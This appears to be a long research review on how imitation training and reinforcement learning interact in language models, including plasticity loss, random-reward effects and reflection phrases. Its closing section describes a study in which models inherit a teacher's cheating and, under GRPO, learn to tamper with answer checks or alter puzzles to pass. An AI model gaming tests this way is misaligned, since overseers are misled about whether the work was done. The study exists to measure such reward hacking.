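Three models that looked equally good after imitation ended at about 60%, 50% and 95%. The first two fell from 80%, but the longer problems were harder for them from the start, so the drop doesn't show that reward made them worse. However, GRPO hardly improved accuracy on the kind of problem that each version's method didn't suit. An accuracy of 11% is close to chance, since a blind guess among eleven possible answers is right 9% of the time. The model earned some reward on those problems, but much of it probably came from luck and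 gave little indication of which reasoning to reinforce.

The mixed version is close to the equal-probability case in the two-strategy example. More than 99% of its groups of eight would contain both methods, so GRPO could compare them on almost every problem. The model learned to match the method to the problem within about 40 updates, then improved more slowly at carrying out each one. It kept both methods even when 90% of the training problems were evaluation problems, because each problem's wording showed which method it needed.

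The KL penalty probably doesn't explain the single-method plateaus, because doubling $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.1 hardly changed the final reward at the default settings. But starting with both methods wasn't always enough. With a learning rate five times higher, the mixed version finished with a reward of just over 50% in three of four settings, which is about what a model would score using only one method. In those runs, the model may have settled on one method before learning to choose between them.

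The difficulty of the problems mattered too. When GRPO used only the shorter problems from the imitation stage, the mixed version reached just 60% on the longer ones, and the other two got slightly worse. These results come from one small model and one artificial task, although a version of the task with 13 numbers gave similar results.

### Runs that settle on the worse format

A model can also get its initial strategies from pretraining. To control that source, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, trained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch on mathematical text and solutions written by other language models. The solutions came from three datasets with recognisable formats: short Python functions by GPT-3.5 (TinyGSM), code between special tags by Mixtral (OpenMathInstruct1), and plain language by a large Llama model (OpenMathInstruct2). The researchers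 then used PPO to train the models on grade-school word problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer.

One format nearly always became dominant, often within the first pass through the problems. In a 150-million-parameter model trained on all three formats, the TinyGSM format displaced the other two, and accuracy rose fastest during the switch. Pass@64 fell slightly by the end of training.

The most common initial format did not always become dominant. One model had seen TinyGSM once and OpenMathInstruct1 four times. Initially, 62% of its answers were in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, but TinyGSM answers were more accurate and their format became dominant. A second model, trained with twice as much OpenMathInstruct1, started with similar shares, and its TinyGSM answers were again more accurate, but the OpenMathInstruct1 format became dominant and overall accuracy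 fell. With GRPO, the same format became dominant in each case, and accuracy in the second case collapsed without recovering.

The two-strategy gradient can't explain the second model's result, because it always raises the share of the better strategy, if slowly. With three options, a common strategy can grow faster than a better one, but both models started with similar shares, so something else must differ, perhaps how quickly each model improves at each format with practice. Zhao and colleagues call the second result a failure of reinforcement learning and report that the most accurate format came to dominate in most of their experiments.

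Initial accuracy doesn't always identify the best format either. In the billion-parameter model trained on all three formats, TinyGSM was initially more accurate than plain language, which was also the rarest format. Plain language still became dominant, and the model finished with higher accuracy than the smaller one trained on the same data. The researchers suggest that larger models have more capacity to reason correctly in words.

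As the formula for right-or-wrong rewards shows, the optimum preserves every format that produces right answers, so the objective doesn't require one format to eliminate the rest. When the researchers raised the KL penalty coefficient from 0.001 to 0.01 under PPO, some plain-language answers survived in the small model, single-attempt accuracy was about the same, and pass@64 held steady. Removing the penalty made little difference compared with the 0.001 setting.

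### A rare action that reward did not repair

A strategy can also fail to become more common even when the model already samples it fairly often. The main example is the repair attempt in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*. In its simulated diagnostic task, an agent asks about symptoms and test results, with a penalty of 0.03 per question, and then commits to an action such as emergency treatment. The four-billion-parameter medical model had learned from near-ideal conversations that included too few high-risk cases.

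When the researchers removed all the high-risk examples, the model never chose emergency treatment. When they kept 30% of them, it chose emergency treatment in 21% of sampled conversations. At that rate, about 85% of groups of eight conversations would include emergency treatment at least once. For each of the 14 high-risk test cases, at least one of 12 attempts was close to the best possible conversation, but the typical attempt was poor, and the average reward on those cases was −0.285.

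Two variants of GRPO were meant to make the good attempts more common. The first gave extra reward for questions that reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition, and the second trained question-asking and decision-making separately.

| | Average reward, high-risk cases | High-risk cases with a near-best attempt in 12 | Questions per case, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | −0.285 | 14 of 14 | 3.0 |
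| Extra reward for informative questions | +0.092 | 2 of 14 | 2.2 |
| Asking and deciding trained separately | +0.040 | 5 of 14 | 4.3 |

Average reward on the dangerous cases improved under both methods, but near-best conversations became much rarer. The model learned to ask too little under the first method and too much under the second. The researchers attribute this to GRPO reinforcing neighbouring strategies that were easier to reach.

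High-risk cases made up only 7% of the test set, and the training cases came from the same simulator. Most of the reward therefore came from patients for whom the emergency procedure was wrong, and the model used the same weights for them as for high-risk patients. The evidence is thin because the researchers ran training only once per method and did not try to repair this model by rewarding the outcome alone. Even so, the result supports their warning about relying on a sampling check.

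### Whether reinforcement learning adds skills

Many of these results fit the view that reinforcement learning only amplifies what a model can already do. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) traces the strongest form of this argument to Yue and colleagues, who found that trained models beat their base models on the first attempt, but the base models often caught up when both had many attempts. On this account, the base models could already produce the right solutions, and training made those solutions more likely.

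Pass@k is an imperfect test of this. If a problem has few possible answers, the base model will eventually guess the right one given enough attempts, which makes it look more capable than it is. A solution with a probability of one in 10,000 will also almost never appear in 64 attempts, so training may seem to add a new skill when it has only made an extremely rare one common.

The case for new skills rests mainly on experiments in which a model learns the parts of a task separately and reinforcement learning has to combine them. Qu used two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit. Each test problem required a sequence of two to four operations that included both, and GRPO rewarded only fully correct working. The table shows the percentage of single attempts that succeeded, before and after GRPO:

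| Training before GRPO | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First operation only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Both operations, never combined | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| Both, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| Both, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

In the second row, all three models carried out each operation almost perfectly on its own, yet the two Qwen models learned nothing from GRPO. They had no successful combination to start from. Gemma did learn, although it had also solved none of the test problems beforehand. Qu checked the training problems and found that Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 at least once in 64 attempts, which was apparently enough.

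A hundred combined examples changed the outcome for the Qwen models. GRPO then raised Qwen3's pass@64 from 18% to 48%, so the model could solve problems it had previously failed in all 64 attempts. GRPO therefore did more than make familiar answers slightly more reliable, although the result doesn't prove that those solutions ever had zero probability.

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, argue more strongly that reinforcement learning creates new combinations of skills. They invented thousands of biographies and taught a small model to recall facts from its training and to read new facts in the prompt. Answering the test questions required both skills. For example, the model had to give the occupation of a business partner of someone named only in the prompt.

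A model fine-tuned directly on combined questions got 90% right when it had seen the pattern of relationships before, but only 18% when a question included a relationship absent from its training questions. Reinforcement learning barely improved that model. A model fine-tuned on the two skills separately started lower on the familiar patterns, at 35%, but improved greatly under GRPO and ended well ahead on questions with unfamiliar relationships. Models that had learned only one of the skills did not generalise well.

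The gains on unfamiliar relationships show that GRPO taught the model to do more than repeat rewarded answers. However, the model with separate skills answered between 24% and 35% of the combined questions correctly before GRPO began, so it had plenty of successes to build on, unlike the Qwen models in the second row of the table.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues found the same dependence when they chained several arithmetic problems together. GRPO taught the model to solve chains of three to five problems when the demonstrations included chains of two, but produced no improvement when they contained only separate problems, even though the model had every skill it needed. They note that this conflicts with work by Yuan and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning did teach models to combine skills they had learned separately. The Gemma result suggests a way to reconcile the two findings,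 since whether reinforcement learning succeeds may depend on a handful of accidental successes that a researcher can easily miss.

Reinforcement learning can extend a skill to harder problems and unfamiliar combinations, but in these experiments it needed some early attempts to earn reward. The imitation stage may also affect whether reinforcement learning extends the model's abilities or mainly makes it more consistent. Qu cites work by Bansal and colleagues in which applying reinforcement learning directly to partly pretrained models raised both first-attempt accuracy and pass@k, while the usual sequence of fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning mostly made the model more consistent.

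### Gains from random rewards

Training can also strengthen a model's habits when the reward contains no information about the task. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and assigned rewards at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. With random rewards, the share of answers in which the model reasoned by writing code, which it had no means of running, rose from 65% to over 90%. Random rewards often failed to improve the accuracy of Llama and OLMo models.

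The gradient formula predicts no such gain. If rewards are random, every strategy has the same expected reward, so $r_i-\bar r$ and the average push are zero for all of them. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, the limit that PPO and GRPO place on how far an update can move a probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 60% can rise to 72%, but one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Common strategies could then gain more probability than rare ones, even without useful feedback.

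Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They derive an upper bound on the clipping effect and conclude that it is too small to teach the model anything directly, although clipping makes its output less varied. Their explanation is that an accurate model produces few wrong answers, so random rewards have few chances to reinforce one. They also report gains in Llama and QwQ models. But most of their tests used MATH-500 as well, and they acknowledge that Oertell and colleagues found no consistent benefit from random rewards and sometimes saw harm.

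The choice of benchmark matters because Qwen seems to have seen MATH-500 before. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem's text. The model reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model of similar size. On a benchmark released after the model, it reproduced none of the problems. The researchers also generated arithmetic problems that the model could not have memorised. Only correct rewards gave steady improvement on these. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewards for wrong answers quickly damaged the model.

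Wu and colleagues found a second source of the apparent gains. The untrained model did much worse when its prompt used the official chat format, which it had not learned. Much of the improvement from training came from adapting to that format, which raised the model's performance roughly to what it would have been with a plain prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a related objection: a model claimed to reason better should at least beat a baseline with good prompting, which requires no training. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) extends the memorisation argument to a newer model, Qwen3-8B, which improved with incorrect rewards while Llama and OLMo models did not.

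Memorised benchmarks can't be the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) observed gains from random rewards on newly generated word problems. They compared two versions of the same OLMo model, one from the end of general pretraining and one from slightly later, after some training on more selective, task-focused data. In each comparison, both versions learned from the same responses with the same random rewards. When the later version had written the responses, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. When the earlier version had written them, the later one gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one 0.6. Since the data and rewards were identical, the difference must come from what each model had already learned.

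The best of the later version's 16 runs on the earlier version's responses rose from 13.5% to 80%, far more than the average gain of 4.5 points. Random rewards seem to push the model in a different direction each time, which sometimes strengthens a useful habit. The prompt also had to evoke the habit. In another test, the researchers replaced the questions with meaningless strings of tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, and accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy never exceeded 23%.

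*Spurious Rewards* is therefore good evidence that training can amplify a habit even when the reward gives no reason to prefer it, but its headline figure is a poor measure of improved reasoning. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, considers the cause of the gains unsettled because the studies used different prompts, clipping rules and models. It also notes that the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a competition set that Qwen2.5-Math could not complete from memory when given 60% of each problem. Training a warm-started model with random rewards and testing it on fresh problems would help to show how much of an improvement came from the reward and how much was already in the prior.

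## How too much imitation makes a model hard to improve

Krishnamurthy and colleagues' single-method models were stuck with one way of reasoning because their demonstrations showed only one. A model can also lose other ways of reasoning if it trains on good demonstrations for too long. Its accuracy may keep rising meanwhile, so the loss often becomes noticeable only when reinforcement learning begins.

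### From repeated examples to near-certain tokens

On the first pass through the data, SFT can teach a model what many solutions have in common, such as their format and usual methods. After many passes, the model has little left to learn except the exact wording of each solution. Each further pass pushes the probability of every demonstrated token closer to 1, even where another token would work equally well.

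*When RL Fails after SFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this in EvoLM-4B, a four-billion-parameter model whose pretraining data excluded the test problems. The paper compared the model after 2 epochs, or passes, of training on 100,000 mathematics examples with the same model after 32, and also measured a less trained version.

| | Less trained | 2 epochs | 32 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
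| Training loss | 0.178 | 0.111 | 0.002 |
| Entropy per token | 0.281 | 0.184 | 0.024 |
| MATH-500, one attempt (%) | 9.7 | 15.2 | 15.8 |
| MATH-500, at least one success in several attempts (%) | 23.4 | 30.5 | 27.0 |

A loss of 0.002 means the model gives each token of a training solution a probability of about 99.8%. At that rate, it would reproduce a 200-token solution word for word about two times in three. With a loss of 0.111, the chance is about one in four billion.

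The fall in entropy matters more for reinforcement learning, because it describes what the model does when it writes its own solutions. If every token were a choice between two words, the less likely word would have a probability of about 4.5% at an entropy of 0.184 and about 0.36% at an entropy of 0.024. If that word leads to a better solution, GRPO can learn this only from a group of responses that contains both words. With eight responses per group, 31% of groups contain both at the higher entropy and 3% at the lower. For the same difference in reward, the average gradient on the less likely word is also about 12 times smaller at the lower entropy.

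In real text, most tokens have an obvious best choice, and a few have several reasonable ones. Liu and colleagues found that the tokens with the largest changes in entropy were mainly logical connectives, the words that link one step of reasoning to the next. Overtraining therefore seems to remove alternatives at the points where a solution could have taken a different course.

### Two epochs against thirty-two

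The researchers then trained both models with GRPO under the same settings. The table shows average scores, in per cent, for both models and a repaired version of the overtrained model.

| Starting model | Before GRPO, overall | After GRPO, overall | After: mathematics | After: other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 epochs | 9.1 | 17.0 | 20.0 | 14.1 |
| 32 epochs | 10.0 | 14.9 | 17.5 | 12.2 |
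| 32 epochs, repaired | 5.4 | 17.5 | 19.7 | 15.3 |

The overtrained model started 0.9 points ahead of the other model and finished 2.1 points behind, gaining 4.9 points while the other gained 7.9. Because it still improved, "fails" in the paper's title is too strong. The final averages don't show whether the overtrained model had stopped improving or was only improving more slowly.

The mathematics scores are the better evidence. The other half of the overall average comes from three multiple-choice tests (GPQA-Diamond, ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Pro), on which guessing would score roughly 25%, 25% and 10%. After GRPO, the two-epoch model scored 13.2%, 22.9% and 6.2%. These below-chance scores suggest that many responses contained no readable choice, so differences on these tests may reflect answer format more than reasoning.

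Thirty-two epochs is also extreme. Liu and colleagues kept the learning rate constant and turned off weight decay, which normally keeps a model's weights from growing too large, so that overtraining would have its full effect. Their experiment shows what prolonged imitation can do, but gives little evidence of how often ordinary training causes the same problem.

A second experiment used Qwen3-8B as a customer-service agent. The model learned from a larger Qwen model's conversations about retail orders and then trained with GRPO on the same kind of task. With moderate imitation, it completed 78.3% of retail tasks, compared with 70.3% after overtraining. Airline tasks were the only test of transfer to another kind of customer service, since both versions had practised only on retail tasks. According to the paper's text, the overtrained model did worse on these too, but in the paper's table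 it did slightly better, completing 19.9% compared with 16.1%.

### Too few alternatives or unresponsive weights

Liu and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to a loss of plasticity, meaning that training on reward can no longer improve the model as much. This could happen because the model samples so few alternatives that there are no differences in reward to learn from, or because its weights have become difficult to change usefully even when the samples are informative.

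Their measurements are evidence that the problem lies partly in the weights. During GRPO, the overtrained model had much larger gradients than the two-epoch model, yet its weights moved less and its reward improved less. The researchers suggest that long imitation leaves the model in a sharp region, where small changes in the weights have large and erratic effects. The optimiser, AdamW, may also contribute. It divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, so large gradients that keep changing direction mostly cancel out and produce small updates.

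Imitation had also moved a small subset of the weights extremely far from their original values. GRPO made much smaller changes, so it was unlikely to move them back.

None of this evidence distinguishes between the two explanations, because the overtrained model also had less varied samples to learn from. A cleaner test would give both models the same informative solutions and measure how quickly each learns.

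Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, ran a test of that kind on pretraining rather than on the handoff to reinforcement learning. They trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters (excluding word embeddings) on eight languages in turn, with five billion tokens of each. After every cycle, they copied the model and measured how quickly the copy learned Vietnamese. The copy was given the text to learn from, so a lack of exploration could not slow it down.

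Every model eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese. The decline began after the first cycle for the smallest model, but only after the seventh, or 280 billion tokens, for a model with 83 million parameters. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues reset the optimiser before each language, so stale optimiser settings can't explain the decline. Language models can evidently lose plasticity through changes in their weights alone, and larger models lose it later. The experiment doesn't show whether a few hundred million tokens of imitation can do the same to a model with billions of parameters.

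### Repairing an overtrained model

The repair in Liu and colleagues' experiment takes place between imitation and reinforcement learning. It has two steps. The first averages every weight of the overtrained model with the corresponding weight of the base model:

$$\theta_{\text{fused}}=\alpha\,\theta_{\text{overtrained}}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{base}}.$$

With the default $\alpha=0.5$, this halves every change that imitation made while keeping its direction.

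The second step targets the neurons behind the overconfidence. The researchers run the base and overtrained models on the same solutions and pick the tokens where the two models' entropies differ most. They then estimate how much each neuron contributed to the overtrained model's score for each of these tokens, and reset the top 1% of neurons for each token to their base-model values.

The repair lowered the model's average score from 10.0 to 5.4, but after GRPO it reached 17.5, the highest of the three. Someone choosing a starting model by its score before GRPO would have rejected the repaired model.

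On mathematics, however, the repaired model scored 19.7, just below the two-epoch model's 20.0. Its overall lead comes from the multiple-choice tests, where scores were near or below chance. The repair therefore seems to recover most of the performance lost to overtraining, but there is little sign that it works better than stopping training earlier. In the customer-service experiment, the repaired model completed 77.0% of retail tasks, slightly fewer than the moderately trained model, although the paper's text describes it as doing at least as well.

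Averaging produced nearly all of the improvement. Without any neuron resets, it brought the overall score to 17.0. The score changed little for $\alpha$ between 0.4 and 0.55, but at 0.6 it fell to 15.8, entirely because of the multiple-choice tests.

The case for resetting neurons is weaker. Resetting the top 0.5% for each token gave 16.7, slightly worse than resetting none. Resetting 1% gave 17.5, 2% gave 17.3 and 4% gave 15.6. The tables have no error bars, and differences this small could easily be due to chance.

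The same repair raised the overall score of the two-epoch model, which was already a good starting point, from 17.0 to 17.6 but lowered its mathematics score from 20.0 to 18.9. The repair also requires the original base model. A loss function designed to limit overconfidence during imitation helped less, with an overall score of 15.2 after the same 32 epochs and GRPO.

### Why the best imitator may be the wrong choice

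Most developers have to choose how many epochs of SFT to run, such as one, two or eight. A natural choice is the version that scores best after SFT, particularly if separate teams handle imitation and reinforcement learning. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested whether this works. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using more than a million GPU hours. Starting from versions of Llama 3, Mistral NeMo and Qwen3, they varied the number and length of the worked solutions and how often each model saw them. They then applied GRPO and tested the resulting models on seven mathematics benchmarks.

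In one set of Llama models, the score after SFT accounted for 43% of the variation in the score after reinforcement learning ($R^2 = 0.43$). Models with higher SFT scores tended to do better after reinforcement learning, so the usual rule has some value, but it failed in predictable ways.

One cause was training on the same data too many times. Eight epochs took four times as much compute as two, and gave a higher score after SFT but a lower one after GRPO. Mistral's score after SFT rose for up to four epochs, but its score after GRPO stopped improving beyond two. The effect was stronger for Qwen3. Imitation greatly improved its score before GRPO, but its score after GRPO fell as the number of epochs increased.

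A little repetition helped, however. In most of the experiments, training twice on half the examples gave better results than training once on all of them, both before and after GRPO.

The other cause was a preference for short solutions. These are easy to learn because they resemble what the model would have written anyway. They raised the score after SFT faster than randomly chosen solutions did, but models trained on them gained less from GRPO and had lower final scores. Kang and colleagues point out that many methods for selecting training data favour this kind of example. For Qwen3, the best final scores came from the longest solutions and from an equal mixture of the longest and shortest. Other selections gave lower final scores than skipping imitation altogether.

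### Better signs of readiness

Kang and colleagues found two measures that predict the final result better. One is the loss on solutions held out of the training data. With enough repetition, this loss rises even while accuracy is still improving. This can happen because accuracy depends only on the final answer, whereas the loss also penalises a model for being very confident in one wording when a correct solution uses another.

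The other measure is pass@k with a large $k$. To estimate it for a problem, the researchers generated $n=256$ responses, counted the number $c$ that were correct, and calculated the chance that a random selection of $k=64$ would include at least one of them:

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

If 4 of the 256 responses are correct, pass@1 is 1.6%, but pass@64 is 69%. Rare correct responses therefore raise pass@64 substantially, and GRPO can reinforce these responses once it samples them.

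The table compares these predictors across models that differed in the number of examples and epochs. A rank correlation of 1 means that a predictor put every model in the right order. For $R^2$, the researchers fitted a line to half of the models and used it to predict the scores of the rest, so the figure for Llama differs from the 0.43 above.

| Predictor | Rank correlation, Llama | Rank correlation, Mistral | $R^2$, Llama | $R^2$, Mistral |
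|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on one attempt | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Held-out loss | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.57 |

Held-out loss isn't comparable across models trained on different kinds of solutions, because each data set has its own held-out examples and some are harder to predict than others. Pass@64 avoids this problem. Across sets of short, long, random and mixed solutions, its rank correlation with the final score was 0.94 for Llama and 0.98 for Mistral, compared with about 0.7 for one-attempt accuracy.

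The same idea would have led to the right checkpoint in Liu and colleagues' experiment. On MATH-500, the 32-epoch model did slightly better than the two-epoch model with one attempt, but worse with several.

These predictions are less reliable than the study's scale suggests, because each comparison covers only 10 to 17 starting models and some of the estimates are very uncertain, including the 0.57 for Mistral. Kang and colleagues left Qwen3 out of these tests because most of its versions finished with similar scores. Still, generating a few hundred responses per problem takes much less compute than a reinforcement learning run, which took them up to five days.

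Some evidence from outside mathematics also supports early checkpoints. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) trained a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, to navigate a simulated app by clicking icons. The model was trained on correct clicks for one to five epochs, and reinforcement learning was then applied to each version. The one-epoch version started with a lower reward but learned faster and finished with the highest. This is only one model in one artificial app, and the comparison uses reward during training rather than success on new tasks. The imitation data also included every direct link between screens, so one epoch may have been enough to learn most of what the agent needed.

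### Copying the sound of reflection

Imitation can also teach a model to sound as if it is reasoning carefully. Models such as DeepSeek-R1 often interrupt themselves with phrases like "wait" or "double-check", and sometimes find a mistake as a result. *SFT or RL?* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2025) argues that vision-language models trained on R1's solutions copy these phrases without the ability behind them, and calls the result "pseudo" reflection.

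R1 can't process images, so in most cases the researchers had GPT-4o describe each picture and gave R1 the description. Another model reworded R1's solutions to remove references to the description, and a checker kept only those with correct answers. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 55,000 solutions that contained reflective phrases lowered its average score on six visual reasoning benchmarks from 31.8 to 21.3.

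The reflective phrases may not have caused the drop. Fine-tuning on 25,000 solutions without them lowered the average almost as much, to 21.6, and fine-tuning on 126,000 such solutions lowered it to 12.7. The reflective examples may even have done less harm than the same number of ordinary ones would have.

The effect on later reinforcement learning was also large. The researchers trained two versions of Qwen2-VL-7B with GRPO, with and without prior imitation of 25,000 solutions. Average scores after GRPO were:

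| Starting model | No imitation | Imitation first |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 32.5 | 19.8 |
| Base | 30.7 | 25.7 |

Training Qwen2.5-VL-3B to imitate even 5,000 examples lowered its final score. After 10,000 examples, it began GRPO with a higher reward than a model without imitation (about 0.20 versus 0.05) but finished with a lower one (about 0.35 versus 0.5).

However, these solutions also came from the set without reflective phrases, so Chen and colleagues never tested whether imitated reflection hinders reinforcement learning. Their result also doesn't necessarily show a loss of plasticity. The demonstrations made the 3B model much worse before any reward was used, which suggests that they suited the task poorly, perhaps because they were written without access to the pictures. The GRPO runs without imitation lasted only 49 updates, and if the runs after imitation were equally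 short, those models had little time to recover.

Models trained without these demonstrations did start using reflective phrases during GRPO. But models that used them more often were not consistently better, so the phrases are a poor guide to how well a model reasons.

### Generalisation lost and partly regained

Prolonged imitation can make a model worse at unfamiliar tasks while it is still improving at familiar ones. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, studied this with a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. (OOD means "out of distribution", or unlike the training data.) For 5, 4, 10 and 7, one answer is (7 − 5) × 10 + 4. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the unfamiliar version, they counted as 11, 12 and 13.

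A Llama model with 11 billion parameters had learned the answer format by checkpoint 50 and did best on the unfamiliar version at checkpoint 140. After that, it got steadily worse at that version, although its accuracy on new problems under the familiar rules kept rising and its loss on them kept falling. As a measure of readiness, held-out loss can show that a model has memorised its examples. But if the held-out examples follow the same rules as the training data, it may not show that the model has become worse at generalising.

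The researchers then started PPO from different checkpoints. It improved performance on the unfamiliar version only from checkpoints between roughly 420 and 1,200, where the model solved about 40% to 80% of familiar problems. At earlier checkpoints the model succeeded too rarely, and at later ones it succeeded so often that there were few failures to compare with. Even within this range, PPO generally didn't take the model above its best result from early imitation.

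Jin and colleagues suggest that reward helps because many problems have several correct answers. Training a model to imitate (7 − 5) × 10 + 4 makes the equally correct 4 + 10 × (7 − 5) less likely, whereas both earn a reward given for reaching 24. Reinforcement learning can therefore stop penalising correct answers that the demonstrations left out.

They found a similar loss and recovery in a more realistic setting, in which Qwen models learned from general reasoning examples and then trained on mathematics with a variant of GRPO called DAPO. These are some of the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, in per cent:

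| | Best early checkpoint | End of imitation | After DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average | 59.7 | 62.5 | 62.9 |
| Unfamiliar tests, average | 55.3 | 51.1 | 54.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 67.1 | 65.7 | 71.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 61.4 | 52.1 | 52.3 |

On the unfamiliar tests, DAPO recovered about 85% of the average performance loss, but only about 36% in a smaller model with 3 billion parameters. The average also combines very different outcomes. The 7-billion-parameter model ended above its early peak on MMLU-Pro, but its ability to follow instructions hardly recovered. Rewarding correct mathematics does little to retrain a model to follow formatting requests, so this loss might persist however long training continued.

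The comparison with the early peak also somewhat favors imitation, because the researchers chose that checkpoint using its results on the unfamiliar tests, which a developer wouldn't normally have when deciding where to stop. For a developer who has already done too much imitation training, partial recovery through reinforcement learning may be the more realistic option.

Jin and colleagues also looked for signs of the forgetting in the weights. A weight matrix can be broken down into a set of directions, each with a strength. In the card game, imitation rotated the directions but hardly changed the strengths. Restoring the earlier directions in the first ten and last five layers of the Llama model recovered some of its performance on the unfamiliar version, but the same procedure made little difference to a Qwen model.

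### Long imitation without the damage

Stopping as early as possible would be a mistake too. Cheng and colleagues, who taught a small model to recall facts and read new ones before reinforcement learning had to combine the two skills, also tested four stages of imitation:

| Steps of imitation | Training loss | Result after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.44 | Poor |
| 2,000 | 0.16 | Much better |
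| 3,000 | 0.05 | Best |
| 4,000 | 0.0004 | About the same |

After 1,000 steps, the model had not learned the separate skills well enough for GRPO to combine them. Between 1,000 and 2,000 steps, its scores before GRPO improved only moderately, but its scores after GRPO rose sharply. Performance after imitation was again a poor guide to the model's readiness for GRPO.

The last row conflicts with a simple account of overtraining. The model in that row had nearly memorised its training data, and its loss was even lower than that of Liu and colleagues' 32-epoch model, yet the model in the last row learned just as well from reward. Its entropy on the test questions had also fallen, from 0.129 at 3,000 steps to 0.071 at 4,000, without any apparent harm.

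A likely reason is that imitation and reinforcement learning covered different tasks. The model had memorised answers to questions that each required one of the two skills, but GRPO rewarded it on questions that required both, where it still had several approaches to try. In the EvoLM experiment, both stages used mathematics problems, so imitation had already committed the model to particular ways of solving the kind of problem that reinforcement learning rewarded.

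Another of Cheng and colleagues' models had almost the same entropy, 0.072, after training directly on combined questions, but it improved far less with GRPO. A model can vary its responses a good deal without ever producing one that works better.

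## How shortcuts in demonstrations grow under reward

A clumsy method usually earns less reward than a good one, so reinforcement learning discourages it, however slowly. A cheat can earn as much as an honest solution, and earn it more often. If the teacher sometimes cheats, a filter that keeps successful attempts also keeps the cheats that pass. The learner then acquires some probability of cheating through imitation, and reinforcement learning makes cheating more common if the reward has the same loophole as the filter. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) followed this whole sequence on a task simple enough to count every cheat.

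### A puzzle with a loophole

Khalifa and colleagues turned Countdown, the number puzzle from the backtracking experiments, into a programming task. The model receives one file with the puzzle and another with a program that checks the answer, and it returns edited versions of both. It can pass by solving the puzzle, but also by tampering with the check or changing the puzzle.

The task therefore has two rewards. The proxy reward, $R_{\text{proxy}}$, is 1 if the returned check passes. The true reward, $R_{\text{true}}$, is 1 if the answer solves the original puzzle. A response with $R_{\text{proxy}}=1$ and $R_{\text{true}}=0$ counts as reward hacking. The researchers trained the model with GRPO on only the proxy reward and a basic reward for correct formatting, and used the true reward only for measurement. In most realistic coding tasks, computing the true reward this way would take too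 many resources or require too much judgment.

The teacher, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote about 16,000 solutions and occasionally cheated when it couldn't find an answer. The researchers followed common practice and kept every solution that passed. That left 15,599, of which roughly 187 (about 1.2%) were cheats. The filter also removed the attempts where the teacher failed without cheating, so in the remaining data, the teacher cheated every time it couldn't solve a puzzle.

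### The same models with and without imitation

Khalifa and colleagues first applied GRPO directly to eight Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Two of them, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat from the reward alone. The other six got better at the puzzles.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models that had not learned to cheat on the 15,599 solutions for five epochs and applied GRPO again. The models hardly cheated after fine-tuning, but during GRPO the cheating rates of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B rose to between 80% and 90%. In the final test, Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 96.3% of puzzles when it always chose its most likely next token and on 85.0% when it sampled normally. Its true success rate fell as the cheating spread, so it was cheating on puzzles it could have solved.

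Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. The large effect therefore comes mainly from two models, and nobody knows why the others were less susceptible.

Imitation changes much more than a model's willingness to cheat, so the comparison alone doesn't show that the 187 cheats were responsible. A further run with Qwen2.5-7B shows that they were. When the researchers removed the cheats from the data and repeated the imitation and GRPO, cheating stayed near zero throughout. The model ended up solving about 78% of the puzzles honestly, the best result in any condition.

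The way Qwen2.5-7B cheated also suggests that it inherited the habit from its teacher's demonstrations. Like its teacher, it almost always tampered with the check, whereas Qwen2.5-3B, which had seen no demonstrations, always changed the puzzle instead.

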